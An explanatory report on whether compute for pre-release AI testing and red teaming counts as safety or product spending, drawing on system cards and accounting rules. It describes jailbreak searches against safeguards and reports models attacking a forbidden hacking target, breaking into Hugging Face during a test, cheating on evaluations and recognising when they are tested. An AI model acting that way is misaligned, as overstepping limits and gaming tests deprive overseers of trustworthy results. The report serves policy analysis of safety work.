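# Does compute spent on pre-deployment evaluation and red teaming count as safety spending or as product cost?

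## What the question is and why the label matters

Before AI companies release a new model, their staff and outside testers measure what it can do, watch how it behaves and try to break through its protections. This testing uses computing power, or compute, which engineers count in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip that trains and runs AI models. A company can report the GPU-hours used for testing as an investment in safety, alongside its research on keeping AI systems under control, or treat them as the quality assurance that any manufacturer does before selling a product. The choice can change how much the company appears to spend on safety, even though the work is the same.

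OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6, a family of three models, in the summer of 2026 is a useful case. OpenAI tested whether the models could help with cyberattacks. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the report on risks and tests that came with the launch, says two of them could find security flaws and write parts of the code that exploits them, but could not carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target by themselves. OpenAI rated all three as "High" capability in cybersecurity, below its top level, and added safeguards, which limit harm from a model in use, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests or by filtering its answers. It then used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents), or about a month on a thousand such chips, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat the safeguards across a wide range of requests. When someone reports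 a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, fixes the gap and tests again. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that only a small group of trusted partners got access at the launch in late June, because the US government had asked for a limited start. The wider launch followed in July.

OpenAI put the previous model, GPT-5.5, through a full set of safety evaluations before releasing it in April, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also attacked the safeguards against cyber misuse. Its researchers needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. A configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version, according to Digital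 Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

When a company tests a model, patches a flaw the testers found and releases the model to customers, someone has to decide whether the testing belongs in the safety budget or the product budget.

### The terms

A pre-deployment evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards before its release. Red teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or other models, to make a model misbehave or to defeat its safeguards. The two only partly overlap. OpenAI's jailbreak search is red teaming, but the company said it would continue the search after launch, so only some of the search's GPU-hours can count as pre-deployment.

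A gating test is one whose result can delay, restrict or stop a release. Anthropic writes in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that its safety evaluations inform whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards it is deployed with, and where the next round of safety training and research should focus. One run can therefore serve both a launch decision and a research programme, which is a large part of why these runs are hard to classify as safety spending or product cost. Anthropic also uses "safety evaluation" more narrowly than many readers would expect, to mean a test of how prone a model is to cause or contribute to harm rather than a test of specific capabilities. OpenAI's check on whether GPT-5.6 could mount a cyberattack would fall outside that definition, though it is a pre-deployment evaluation and bears on safety.

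R&D compute is the computing power a company uses to develop models rather than to serve customers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, makes the same distinction when it divides AI companies' spending into R&D compute, non-R&D compute, staffing and everything else.

A safety share is a fraction:

safety share = compute counted as safety work ÷ a stated total

The total may be R&D compute or all the compute the company uses, and a share means little until the reader knows which. OpenAI's 700,000 GPU-hours are a possible numerator, but without a total the reader can't tell whether they are a large share or a tiny one. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a made-up disclosure in which the share for one company over one period can be 4%, nearly 6% or 8%, depending on the numerator and denominator. Research that does little to make models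 more capable takes 4% of all the company's compute. The same research takes nearly 6% of R&D compute, which is 68% of the company's total. Another 4% of the company's compute runs classifiers that check customers' traffic for misuse, and counting those as well brings the share of all compute to 8%.

### The two answers

The case for calling the tests safety investment is that people run them to prevent harm, a bad result can stop a launch, and the harm would fall largely on people who never bought the product. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, observes that pre-release testing is standard in industries where the main risk is to the consumer. Carmakers crash-test their cars, and toymakers check for choking hazards. A powerful AI model differs because it can endanger the public even if the company only possesses it or uses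 it internally. Thieves might steal it, employees might misuse it, or the model itself might pursue goals that nobody intended.

However, if the danger begins before release, as METR argues, a test scheduled around the launch date comes too late for much of it. METR calls pre-deployment testing probably necessary but insufficient, and wants companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. Events have since supported that view. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. A check before internal use guards against harms that no customer is paying to avoid, while a check in the last days before a launch looks more like a carmaker's product testing.

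The other answer is that testing is a product cost, because no responsible producer could sell a model without it. Brake tests are a cost of the car in the same way, and nobody treats them as a carmaker's contribution to the public good, even though they protect pedestrians as well as drivers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the purpose of red teaming depends on who is doing it, and that developers of commercial products may care mainly about product safety, which can range from preventing false outputs to complying with regulations.

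OpenAI's own documents give this answer a lot of support. The GPT-5.6 card has chapters on biological and cyber risk, but also on factual errors, the quality of health advice, and whether the model destroys a user's work. For the last of these, testers plant changes in a user's files and score how well the model completes its task without overwriting them. The flagship model scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5. Anyone paying for a coding assistant would want that test for their own benefit. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported its safety evaluations in the same sentence as feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners.

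The case for calling this compute a product cost is weaker where customers would never notice the result. Few buyers can tell whether a model would help somebody build a biological weapon, and fewer would pay extra to be sure that it wouldn't. Safeguards can even make the product worse. OpenAI said that its cyber safeguards for the flagship GPT-5.6 model block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and conceded that they can get in the way of harmless users. Accepting that loss is consistent with putting safety ahead of sales, but also with calculating that a scandal, or a government that can ask for a launch to be restricted, would hurt the company more than annoying some customers.

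### Who relies on the label

The label matters to the public when they judge a company's safety promises. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to give 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Nobody can rank the two figures without knowing what each company counted and what total it divided by. Organisations that grade AI companies on safety face a harder version of this problem because they need figures that mean the same thing at every company. More such figures are likely. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the allocation of compute as one of three public measures of AI development, and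 the company plans to have outside evaluators monitor it.

The label matters to investors. A product cost returns with every new model, so they will want to know how it grows. Money that a company describes as safety investment looks more like a choice, one that managers could reverse in a bad year or that signals a willingness to give up profit. The question is now a practical one for Anthropic, which filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for its planned sale of shares to the public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the filing that the company played down its willingness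 to pay real costs for safety and tried to sound as much like a normal business as it could. If he is right, a company has a motive to describe the same test run as ordinary business to shareholders and as a sacrifice to everyone else.

The label matters most to lawmakers, because companies change their behaviour in response to how a rule classifies their activities. Some researchers want minimum shares for safety research, and others want limits on the compute used to make models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, argue that any definition has to keep working when companies adjust or reframe their activities to escape it. A minimum safety share also depends on its definition. If release tests count towards it, a company can meet some or perhaps all of the requirement with tests it was going to run anyway.

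If the case for a minimum on safety compute rests on what safety research teaches, letting companies meet it with routine release tests would reduce its benefit. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, safety research builds knowledge that makes later, stronger systems less dangerous. In one set of simulations, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, though these percentages depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. A routine test that clears one model for sale adds to this knowledge only if it teaches the company something that carries over to the next model.

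Testing is also becoming more expensive. Axios reported that the largest tests of models' security skills use so much compute that building them is becoming unaffordable, while some outside testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks. As tests use more compute, the share of spending attributed to safety depends more on whether the company counts testing as safety spending or product cost.

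### Usefulness, additionality and the accounting line

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing what a test achieves with why the company paid for it and how the accounts classify it. The fact that a test prevents harm doesn't show that the company paid for it as a safety investment, and a test paid for from the launch budget can still be valuable safety work.

A test is useful if it lowers the chance or scale of harm. Whether it does so is a technical question, and the amount of compute used does not settle it. In six hours of work on GPT-5.5, the British institute found a weakness that affected every request in the set. That was a very useful result, although the institute could not confirm that the last repair worked. A test that uses far more compute may achieve little. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn to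 recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when observed can pass even a very large test without being safe.

Additionality is about whether the company did more than its business required. Measuring it means estimating which tests the same company would have run if it cared about safety only insofar as it affected profits. Any compute spent beyond that baseline is additional. Suppose a purely commercial OpenAI would have spent 500,000 GPU-hours on the jailbreak search to protect its reputation and keep governments content. Then only 200,000 of the 700,000 GPU-hours would be additional, though all of them might have been useful. This is the hardest of the questions to answer because no one can observe what the purely commercial company would have done. OpenAI said that it tested the safeguards for GPT-5.6 more intensively than for any earlier release. The extra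 testing might reflect concern for safety beyond profit, or it might be what selling a more capable model now requires. The baseline also changes, because a test stops being additional once a law or a large customer requires it, even if the test itself stays the same.

The accounting line, meaning where the company records the cost, is a matter of convention. Dean and Larsen would first record evaluations alongside the company's coding assistants as internal inference, which means running models for the company's own purposes. Published accounts are much less detailed. When Epoch AI broke down Anthropic's spending, it could not separate out the cost of staff, let alone the cost of tests.

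A test of an AI model can be valuable for safety and still be a product cost. Crash tests, for example, save lives, but carmakers would run them anyway, and the cost is part of making the car. Safety spending can also turn out to have no safety value, as when a company pays for a new kind of test that no customer or regulator asked for, books it as research, and learns nothing from it.

Work can also move from one budget line to another as it matures. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a red-teaming method that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) called this "a research problem" on which progress might be hard to predict. The company finished the automated system in October. Building it was research by any ordinary standard. If Anthropic now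 runs the system on every new model before launch, the runs will increasingly resemble routine product inspection, even though they will find just as many jailbreaks.

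## Listing the test runs and measuring the compute they use

Classifying test compute requires a list of the tests a company ran. System cards are the best public starting point, but companies organise them by type of risk and rarely say how much compute a test used. To be usable, the list needs a line for every run, giving the model version, whether its safeguards were on, the date, the decision that depended on the result, and the GPU-hours. It should include runs from well before launch. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend and whose results can prevent wide use of Astra models inside the company.

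Six example runs cover most of what such a list will contain. They come from the Astra card and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both published in the same week of September.

- A: dangerous-capability evaluation without safeguards. OpenAI took a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which answers requests that the released model would refuse, and asked it to predict unpublished laboratory results on how bat coronaviruses enter mammalian cells. It scored 0.45, well short of the 0.75 that OpenAI provisionally treats as a warning sign.
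- B: red teaming of the safeguards. OpenAI searched automatically for new ways to jailbreak Astra, and four private organisations attacked it too. OpenAI's own search turned up jailbreaks that got help with writing exploits, and the company then added mitigations. The outside teams found nothing that met its criteria for a serious jailbreak.
- C: tests for deception and other misaligned behaviour. OpenAI set its models hacking puzzles that were extremely hard or impossible, and planted an easier target nearby that was off limits. The flagship GPT-5.6 model, without its production safeguards, attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never did.
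- D: regression tests of refusals, errors and reliability. These check that a new model has not become worse at something the old one did well. OpenAI reruns conversations in which users flagged factual errors, for example, and checks that the model still answers harmless questions. On harmless biology requests, Astra's score for avoiding needless refusals slipped from 0.989 to 0.978.
- E: general capability benchmarks. Anthropic gives these about 40 of its card's 210 or so pages, with tests of coding, legal work, reading charts and much else.
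- F: research to build new tests. OpenAI added three biology tests based on unpublished experiments and surveyed 14 outside experts to help set the thresholds. It retired an older test partly because some versions of the model had worked out, from the name of a variable, that each question had exactly one right answer.

The letters classify runs by what they do, not by whether they count as safety work. Some runs fit under two letters. When OpenAI replays old jailbreaks against a new model, it tests the safeguards (B) and checks for backsliding (D). A workable rule is to put the search for new attacks under B and the replay of known ones under D, because the replay uses a fixed set and has a predictable cost, while the search can go on for as long as the company wants to pay for it.

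### Testing before and after safeguards are added

A dangerous-capability evaluation without safeguards (A) estimates the harm a model could do if its safeguards failed, whether because someone found a jailbreak, stole the model or trained it to stop refusing. Red teaming of the safeguards (B) estimates how likely they are to fail.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, show why a company needs to test both a model's knowledge and its compliance with dangerous requests. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough to get past the safety filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, both scored between 70% and 75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer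 than 15%. A knowledge test alone would have missed that difference. A compliance test alone would have missed that o1 would be more dangerous than Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro if both models' safeguards failed, because Gemini also complied with fewer than 15% of the requests but scored only 45% on knowledge.

Refusals can also distort a capability test. Astra refused many of the questions on a 60-question test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons and scored 63%, below OpenAI's threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct to get an upper bound, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI would have drawn the wrong conclusion about this test if it had relied on the first score alone.

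This means one line in a system card may stand for several runs. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic also keeps a helpful-only version. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, had access to four versions of Astra, two of them with safeguards. Running a full test set on four versions uses about four times as much compute as running it on one.

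### Estimating the compute

Most of this testing consists of running a model that already exists, so an outsider can estimate the compute with a short formula:

test compute ≈ tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × 2 FLOP × active parameters

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Active parameters are the internal numbers a model uses to process each token, which in many large models are only a fraction of all parameters. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which is where the 2 comes from.

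Suppose a company has 10,000 tasks and makes 10 attempts at each, using 200,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 20 billion tokens. If the model has 200 billion active parameters, each token takes about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The whole set then takes about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.008% of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. Repeating the set on 50 checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) would bring the total to 0.4%. The tests would be a smaller share of the company's R&D compute, which includes more than the final training run.

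The number of tokens per attempt varies widely between tests. *Risky-Bench* (2026), which tests the safety of AI agents that help with everyday tasks, used about 150,000. That is close to the assumption above, but the count is rough, because at the paper's listed prices it implies a total cost of about $1,050 for Claude Haiku 4.5, while the paper reports $500. *CFAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on construction companies' finances, used about 51,000. MLE-Bench, in which agents enter data science competitions, used 1.9 million, calculated from the totals in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of published testing costs.

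The formula needs the number of tokens the model processed, which can be lower than the number sent to it. An agent sends the model its whole history again at every step, which is why about 97% of the tokens in *CFAgentBench* are input. If the system has stored its work on the earlier steps, the model doesn't process those tokens again, so counting every token sent overstates the compute.

OpenAI reported the compute for its jailbreak searches in GPU-hours, which allows a rough comparison. An A100 chip can do at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the numerical precision normally used in AI work. The table uses an assumed average of a third of that speed.

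| Testing | Estimated FLOP | Share of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run |
|---|---|---|
| Basic set, run once | 8 × 10²¹ | 0.008% |
| Basic set on 50 checkpoints | 4 × 10²³ | 0.4% |
| Same tasks at 1.9 million tokens per attempt, run once | 7.6 × 10²² | 0.076% |
| Same long tasks on 50 checkpoints | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.8% |
| Jailbreak search for Astra, measured part (200,000 GPU-hours) | 7.5 × 10²² | 0.075% |
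| Jailbreak search for GPT-5.6 (700,000 GPU-hours) | 2.6 × 10²³ | 0.26% |

On these assumptions, the search for GPT-5.6 took about 30 times as much compute as one pass through the basic set. Someone who estimated a company's testing compute from its list of benchmarks alone could miss most of it.

The formula leaves out the extra work of relating each token to everything before it, which grows with the length of the text. It also leaves out the virtual machines that agents work in, runs that crash, and chips that sit idle while an agent waits for a program to finish. The most important omission may be the other models that take part in a test. OpenAI used more than 54,000 past tasks to simulate how Astra would behave as a coding agent for its own staff. One AI system simulated the tools, another looked for misbehaviour, and GPT-5.6 did the same tasks for comparison. A grader as large as the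 tested model that reads every transcript once will roughly double the compute.

### What raises the cost

Long agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools, increase compute use fastest. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser without expert guidance and let it run up to 64 helper agents at once. After 29 hours, it had an attack that worked on a build without some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. A single attempt on that scale almost certainly needs many times the 200,000 tokens in the worked example.

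Elicitation adds training compute to the total. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running the model, because it also involves calculating how to adjust each parameter. Fine-tuning the example model on a billion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 15% of the compute used for the basic test set. Reinforcement learning would take more because the model has to generate attempts to learn from. Elicitation also has no obvious stopping point. OpenAI tried several methods of prompting and tool use on Astra, and still describes its results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

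Automated red teaming is just as open-ended, and its GPU-hours are hard to compare between releases. OpenAI reported 200,000 for Astra and 700,000 for GPT-5.6 two months earlier, but the lower figure doesn't show that it tested Astra less. The Astra figure covers one measured portion of the work and excludes the compute used by the attacking models. OpenAI also says that its newer attackers find more with the same compute.

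Repeating test runs multiplies their cost. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks. Running each combination eight times to see how reliable the agents are would raise that to about $320,000, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Testing multiple checkpoints of a model has the same effect. Researchers found that testing all 2,464 saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of small research models, could cost more than the original training. This is far from true of the largest models, whose training is vastly more expensive.

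Most published costs are in dollars. *EarlyEval* (2026) gives the price of one pass through several coding benchmarks, and the survey of testing costs covers a wider range.

| Test | Cost of one evaluation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Construction finance tasks | about $12 to $57, on three Claude models | *CFAgentBench* |
| Safety of everyday agents | about $50 to $500 | *Risky-Bench* |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | several hundred dollars | *EarlyEval* |
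| SWE-bench Multimodal (the same with images) | over $2,200 for the costliest of three models | *EarlyEval* |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | about $8 to $2,829 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| MLE-Bench (data science competitions) | about $5,500 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| PaperBench (reproducing 20 research papers) | about $9,500 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |

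These are mostly prices that outsiders pay, which include the seller's margin, so a company testing its own model will usually pay less. They are also small compared with the $50 million to $100 million that the survey gives for training a leading model. The leaderboard's entire $40,000 is less than 0.1% of that. The totals grow when a company runs many tests repeatedly. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) put the cost of thoroughly evaluating AI capabilities at millions of dollars a year.

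*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of benchmarking was holding steady or rising even as the price of running a model of a given ability fell, and attributes this to larger models that reason at greater length. Cottier concludes that, because prices are falling, many users may soon be able to afford a capability that is expensive to bring out in a test today, so a company that waits for the test to become affordable will learn about the danger too late.

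A high cost is weak evidence of a good test, though. On one web-browsing benchmark, one agent scored 40% at a cost of $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. Researchers could cut the compute for a large set of simple question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, they have so far cut it only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Two companies could therefore learn the same amount about their models but report very different amounts of compute.

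### Outside testers are short of time and access

Rising costs are hardest on testers outside the companies, some of whom also have far less time with each new model than they used to. They often share one connection with other testers, Axios reported in July 2026. The connection has a cap on requests, which they reach before they can finish a large evaluation. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, traced these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with the companies.

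Building harder tests involves large costs besides compute. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, built on serious, undisclosed software flaws. Chris Canal, its chief executive, told Axios that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. That could be more than the leaderboard spent on all its tests. Canal also said the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

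The Astra card, published less than two months later, shows the same pressure. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra for three days, with a fast connection for only two. It found little misbehaviour in some of its tests, but said this was not substantial evidence either way, because it had little time and Astra's outputs often included remarks about being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute could not complete its agentic tests of how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour by Astra.

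*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) described the problem and proposed three standard levels of access, from seeing only a model's answers to examining its inner workings with full information about it. Recording the access level beside each outside run would help readers interpret the GPU-hours, because a low figure might mean that the testers needed little compute or that the company allowed them little.

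### Choices about what to count

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wants outside testing to happen during training, because a misaligned model could do harm long before release. That would make the compute harder to find in a company's records, since a test that runs inside a training job may be recorded as training. A sensible rule is to count only the compute that the company wouldn't have used without the test. During Astra's training, OpenAI had another model read Astra's reasoning to track how often Astra reasoned about its own grading. Training had already produced that reasoning, so only the compute used to read it counts. If a company runs a separate set of tasks on a checkpoint, all the compute used for those tasks counts.

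The same rule helps when one run serves both safety and marketing. OpenAI's launch post for Astra advertised the result of the forbidden-target test (C) as a reason for customers to trust the model with their work. In the post, GPT-5.6 went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while the figure in the system card is 55.4%, perhaps because the two count different actions. Anthropic likewise put the results of its automated alignment assessment in the launch post for Claude Fable 5, just before the comments from early customers. Advertising a result uses no extra compute, so the run should appear once in the inventory with both uses noted. If the company reruns a test only to produce a chart for the launch, that is a separate run with its own purpose.

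Compute used by outside testers is easy to miss or count twice. The tested model usually runs on the developer's chips, even when someone else designs the test. Apollo ran one scenario with Astra at least 30,000 times. If testers connect through the same service as paying customers, the company may record their runs as customer traffic, which falls outside R&D compute. Testers may also run their own models. In one of the British institute's tests, other models simulated every tool Astra tried to use. The simplest solution is for the developer to count what runs on its hardware and for the testers to report the rest.

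Compute figures such as GPU-hours leave out almost all staff time. For example, OpenAI had 12 scientists with PhDs take one of its biology tests to find out how well people do on it, and brought 25 specialists together for two days to discuss threats from future models.

Measuring compute also leaves out the cost of delay. If a company holds back a model for a month because of a bad test result, it loses a month of sales and perhaps some customers to a rival. The test may have taken a few hundred GPU-hours, and the chips reserved for serving the model can do other work in the meantime.

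## How accounting rules and manufacturers classify testing

Accountants, statisticians and tax authorities have classified tests for decades to separate research and development from ordinary production. None of their rules has a category for safety, but their distinctions still help with AI because they show which features of a test affect its classification and how easily the same test can change category.

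### Tests in company accounts

American companies decide what counts as R&D under ASC 730, a part of the US accounting standards that dates from 1974. KPMG's handbook *Research and development* (2025) reprints the standard's examples. R&D includes "testing in search for or evaluation of product or process alternatives" and testing prototypes before production. It excludes "quality control during commercial production including routine testing of products" and routine efforts to improve a product already on sale.

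The classification therefore depends largely on timing. OpenAI questioned Astra about bat coronaviruses and checked that it still answered harmless biology questions before the model was in production, so on a plain reading both tests would be R&D. If OpenAI repeated the second check on a small update to a model that customers were already using, the cost would probably count as routine testing. Outsiders would struggle to see the difference, because companies have to disclose their total R&D expense but not how much of it they spent on tests.

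According to KPMG, work needed to win a regulator's approval is also generally R&D, however likely approval is. A test can therefore be R&D even when the law requires it. After approval, the cost of routine compliance may instead belong with selling and administrative costs.

Most other large economies use the international standards written by the IASB, or something close to them. *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (2004) separates research from development. Research includes searching for and evaluating alternatives, and companies expense it immediately. Development includes testing a prototype or an alternative the company has already chosen. A company records development costs as part of an asset on its balance sheet if it can meet six conditions, including showing how the asset will probably bring in economic benefits. If an AI company ran the same evaluation on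 three candidate models and then again on the one it picked, the first round would look like research and the second like development. A company that can't separate the two phases has to treat all of the project's spending as research.

Because of the condition about economic benefits, a company that adds the cost of its tests to the recorded value of a model is telling its auditors that it will probably earn back that cost from the model. It would be odd for the company to then describe the same cost to the public as a sacrifice for safety.

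In 2009 the board's interpretations committee considered a question similar to the AI one. Companies had begun paying to comply with REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, which requires manufacturers to register their substances and supply safety data, and the question was how to account for the cost. The committee declined to write special guidance because it thought the IASB standard was already sufficient, so compulsory safety work did not get its own category.

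### What statisticians count as R&D

Governments use the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* to measure national R&D, and it defines R&D more strictly than company accounts do. Work counts as R&D only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Routine testing doesn't count, even when research staff do it, and neither does standard benchmarking or routine compliance with regulations. Devising a new or much better way to test something does count, even in a laboratory that mostly checks products against standards.

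The OECD's treatment of prototypes is the most useful part for AI. In its example of a pump for corrosive liquids, engineers build several prototypes, run different chemicals through them until the pumps wear out, and use any failures to improve the design. All of that is R&D. The R&D ends once the engineers have made the necessary changes and the tests have gone well. Likewise, trial production of a warplane after its prototype has passed its tests is not R&D, but if the trials reveal a problem that needs new experimental work, that work counts as "feedback R&D".

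OpenAI's search for new jailbreaks resembles the pump tests because nobody knows beforehand what the attackers will find, and the findings lead to changes in the safeguards. Replaying the same attacks on the next model is closer to a routine test. The manual also excludes using standard methods to verify software security, though new security techniques can count.

Statisticians and accountants can classify the same evaluation run differently. The OECD counts prototypes that test a risky technical idea as R&D, but excludes pre-production units that a company uses to obtain a technical or legal certificate. KPMG would generally treat work towards official approval as R&D. If a government began to require a fixed set of tests before release, those tests could appear as R&D in a company's accounts but be missing from the national R&D figures.

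### The software rules

Accounting rules for software determine whether a company records a cost as an expense immediately or capitalises it, which means adding it to the value of an asset and spreading it over several years. Crowe's *How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026) points out that the US has no accounting standard specific to AI. According to KPMG's *Software data costs* (2026), AI models follow the same rules as other software. A model that customers can reach only through the company's servers counts as "internal-use" software, even if millions of people use it. A model that customers license and run themselves is external-use software.

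For external-use software, a company expenses all costs as R&D until it reaches technological feasibility. Deloitte's *Accounting for Costs Incurred in the Application of Agile Software Development* quotes the definition, under which a company reaches that point when it has finished the planning, designing, coding and testing needed to show that the product can meet its specifications. The company then capitalises the cost of further testing until general release. For internal-use software, it capitalises costs from the time managers have committed the money and the project will probably succeed until substantially all the testing is complete.

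A revision that takes effect for financial years beginning after 15 December 2027 makes the start of capitalisation depend more explicitly on testing. EY (2025) explains that a project with novel or unproven features is treated as uncertain until the company has resolved the uncertainty through coding and testing. Many tests of a leading model will probably come before that point, and companies will charge them as expenses. The revision does not cover the cost of training AI models, according to Thomson Reuters' *FASB unveils new rules streamlining internal software accounting for modern development methods*, so companies will have to use their judgement.

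Testing costs are even harder to capitalise when the computing power is shared. According to KPMG, a company can capitalise only direct costs under the internal-use rules, and cloud computing that serves several projects is usually an indirect cost. The cost of a chip cluster that tests all of a company's models would therefore normally be an expense.

Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development* covers companies that use AI to write software, but its main principle, that accounting treatment depends on the activity and not on which team or tool carried it out, also applies to test runs. In one example, a company buys a million AI credits and uses 200,000 to develop a new product, 100,000 to maintain old software and 50,000 for general research. Only the 200,000 can go into the cost of the new product. If an AI agent does several of these things in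 one session and the company can't reliably separate them, the company may not be able to capitalise any of the cost. Deloitte also warns that dividing a shared bill by headcount or labour hours doesn't make it a direct cost. Anyone who wants to count part of a mixed test run as safety work would likely need records that reliably separate that part from the rest.

### The design or the unit

US tax law has the clearest wording on testing. Section 174 of the Internal Revenue Code and its regulations define research costs, and section 41 gives a tax credit for some of them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) excludes quality-control testing from research and defines it as checking "whether particular units of materials or products conform to specified parameters". The exclusion does not cover "testing to determine if the design of the product is appropriate".

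The Federal Register (1994) explains where the exception came from. Regulations from 1957 had excluded ordinary quality-control testing, and companies wanted to know whether they could still count validation testing, which checks that a design does what its makers intended. The Treasury confirmed that they could. It has since renumbered the paragraph, but the sentence on design is unchanged in the later text published by Tax Notes.

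Sections 174 and 41 treat costs after a launch differently. The Treasury refused some companies' request for a fixed cut-off at the start of commercial production, according to the Federal Register's *Research Expenditures* (2014), so a cost can still count under section 174 after production begins, as long as the company remains uncertain about the design. The credit in section 41 stops at commercial production. It also requires uncertainty, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) defines as lacking the information to establish how to develop or improve the product, or what its appropriate design is. *Quality control testing*, a guide from the tax advisers Swanson Reed, gives the regulations' example of a company that tests nozzles to see whether they work as the manufacturer specified, which is routine testing because the company isn't developing a nozzle.

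Manufacturers have long made the same distinction. A carmaker crashes a few cars to test the design and inspects every car for faults in assembly. US law requires makers of cellulose insulation to do both kinds of test. A product must first pass qualification testing. *Production testing*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, then requires the company to test the insulation periodically during production to show that it is "substantially similar to the product which passed the qualification testing".

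Copies of an AI model have almost no variation between them because their weights, the numbers that training produces, are identical. A computer can confirm this in moments by comparing files. Pre-release tests therefore resemble crash tests more than assembly-line inspection. This is true even when testers run a task ten times, because the model's answers may differ but every run tests the same design.

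AI has something like unit inspection, though most of it happens after launch. Identical weights can behave differently on different chips or because of errors in the serving software. In 2025, Anthropic traced weeks of degraded answers from Claude to three bugs in its serving systems. Checking that each new installation works like the tested one is quality control in the tax sense. A classifier that screens answers before they reach customers is arguably quality control too, since it inspects each output against a fixed standard.

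Updates are harder to classify because each one has new weights and so is, strictly speaking, a new design. However, a company that releases an update every few weeks and runs the same 500 questions with the same pass mark is mostly checking that the new version is as good as the last one that passed, which is very close to what the insulation makers do. The more the company fixes in advance (the questions, the method, the threshold), the more the run looks like inspection. If engineers start investigating a surprising result, that investigation is research again.

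The table applies these rules to the six example runs. The rules are general and were not written for AI, so the table is an interpretation, and an auditor could reasonably disagree with parts of it.

| Test run | ASC 730 | *Frascati Manual* | US tax definition of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dangerous-capability evaluation of a new model | R&D | R&D if the outcome is uncertain and can change the model | Research |
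| B: search for new jailbreaks before release | R&D | R&D | Research |
| C: tests of a new model for deception | R&D | R&D if the outcome is uncertain and can change the model | Research |
| D: fixed regression tests on a small update | Probably not R&D | Not R&D | Probably quality control |
| E: standard capability benchmarks | R&D if they guide development | R&D only if they mainly serve a research project | Research if they test the design |
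| F: research to build new tests | R&D | R&D | Research |

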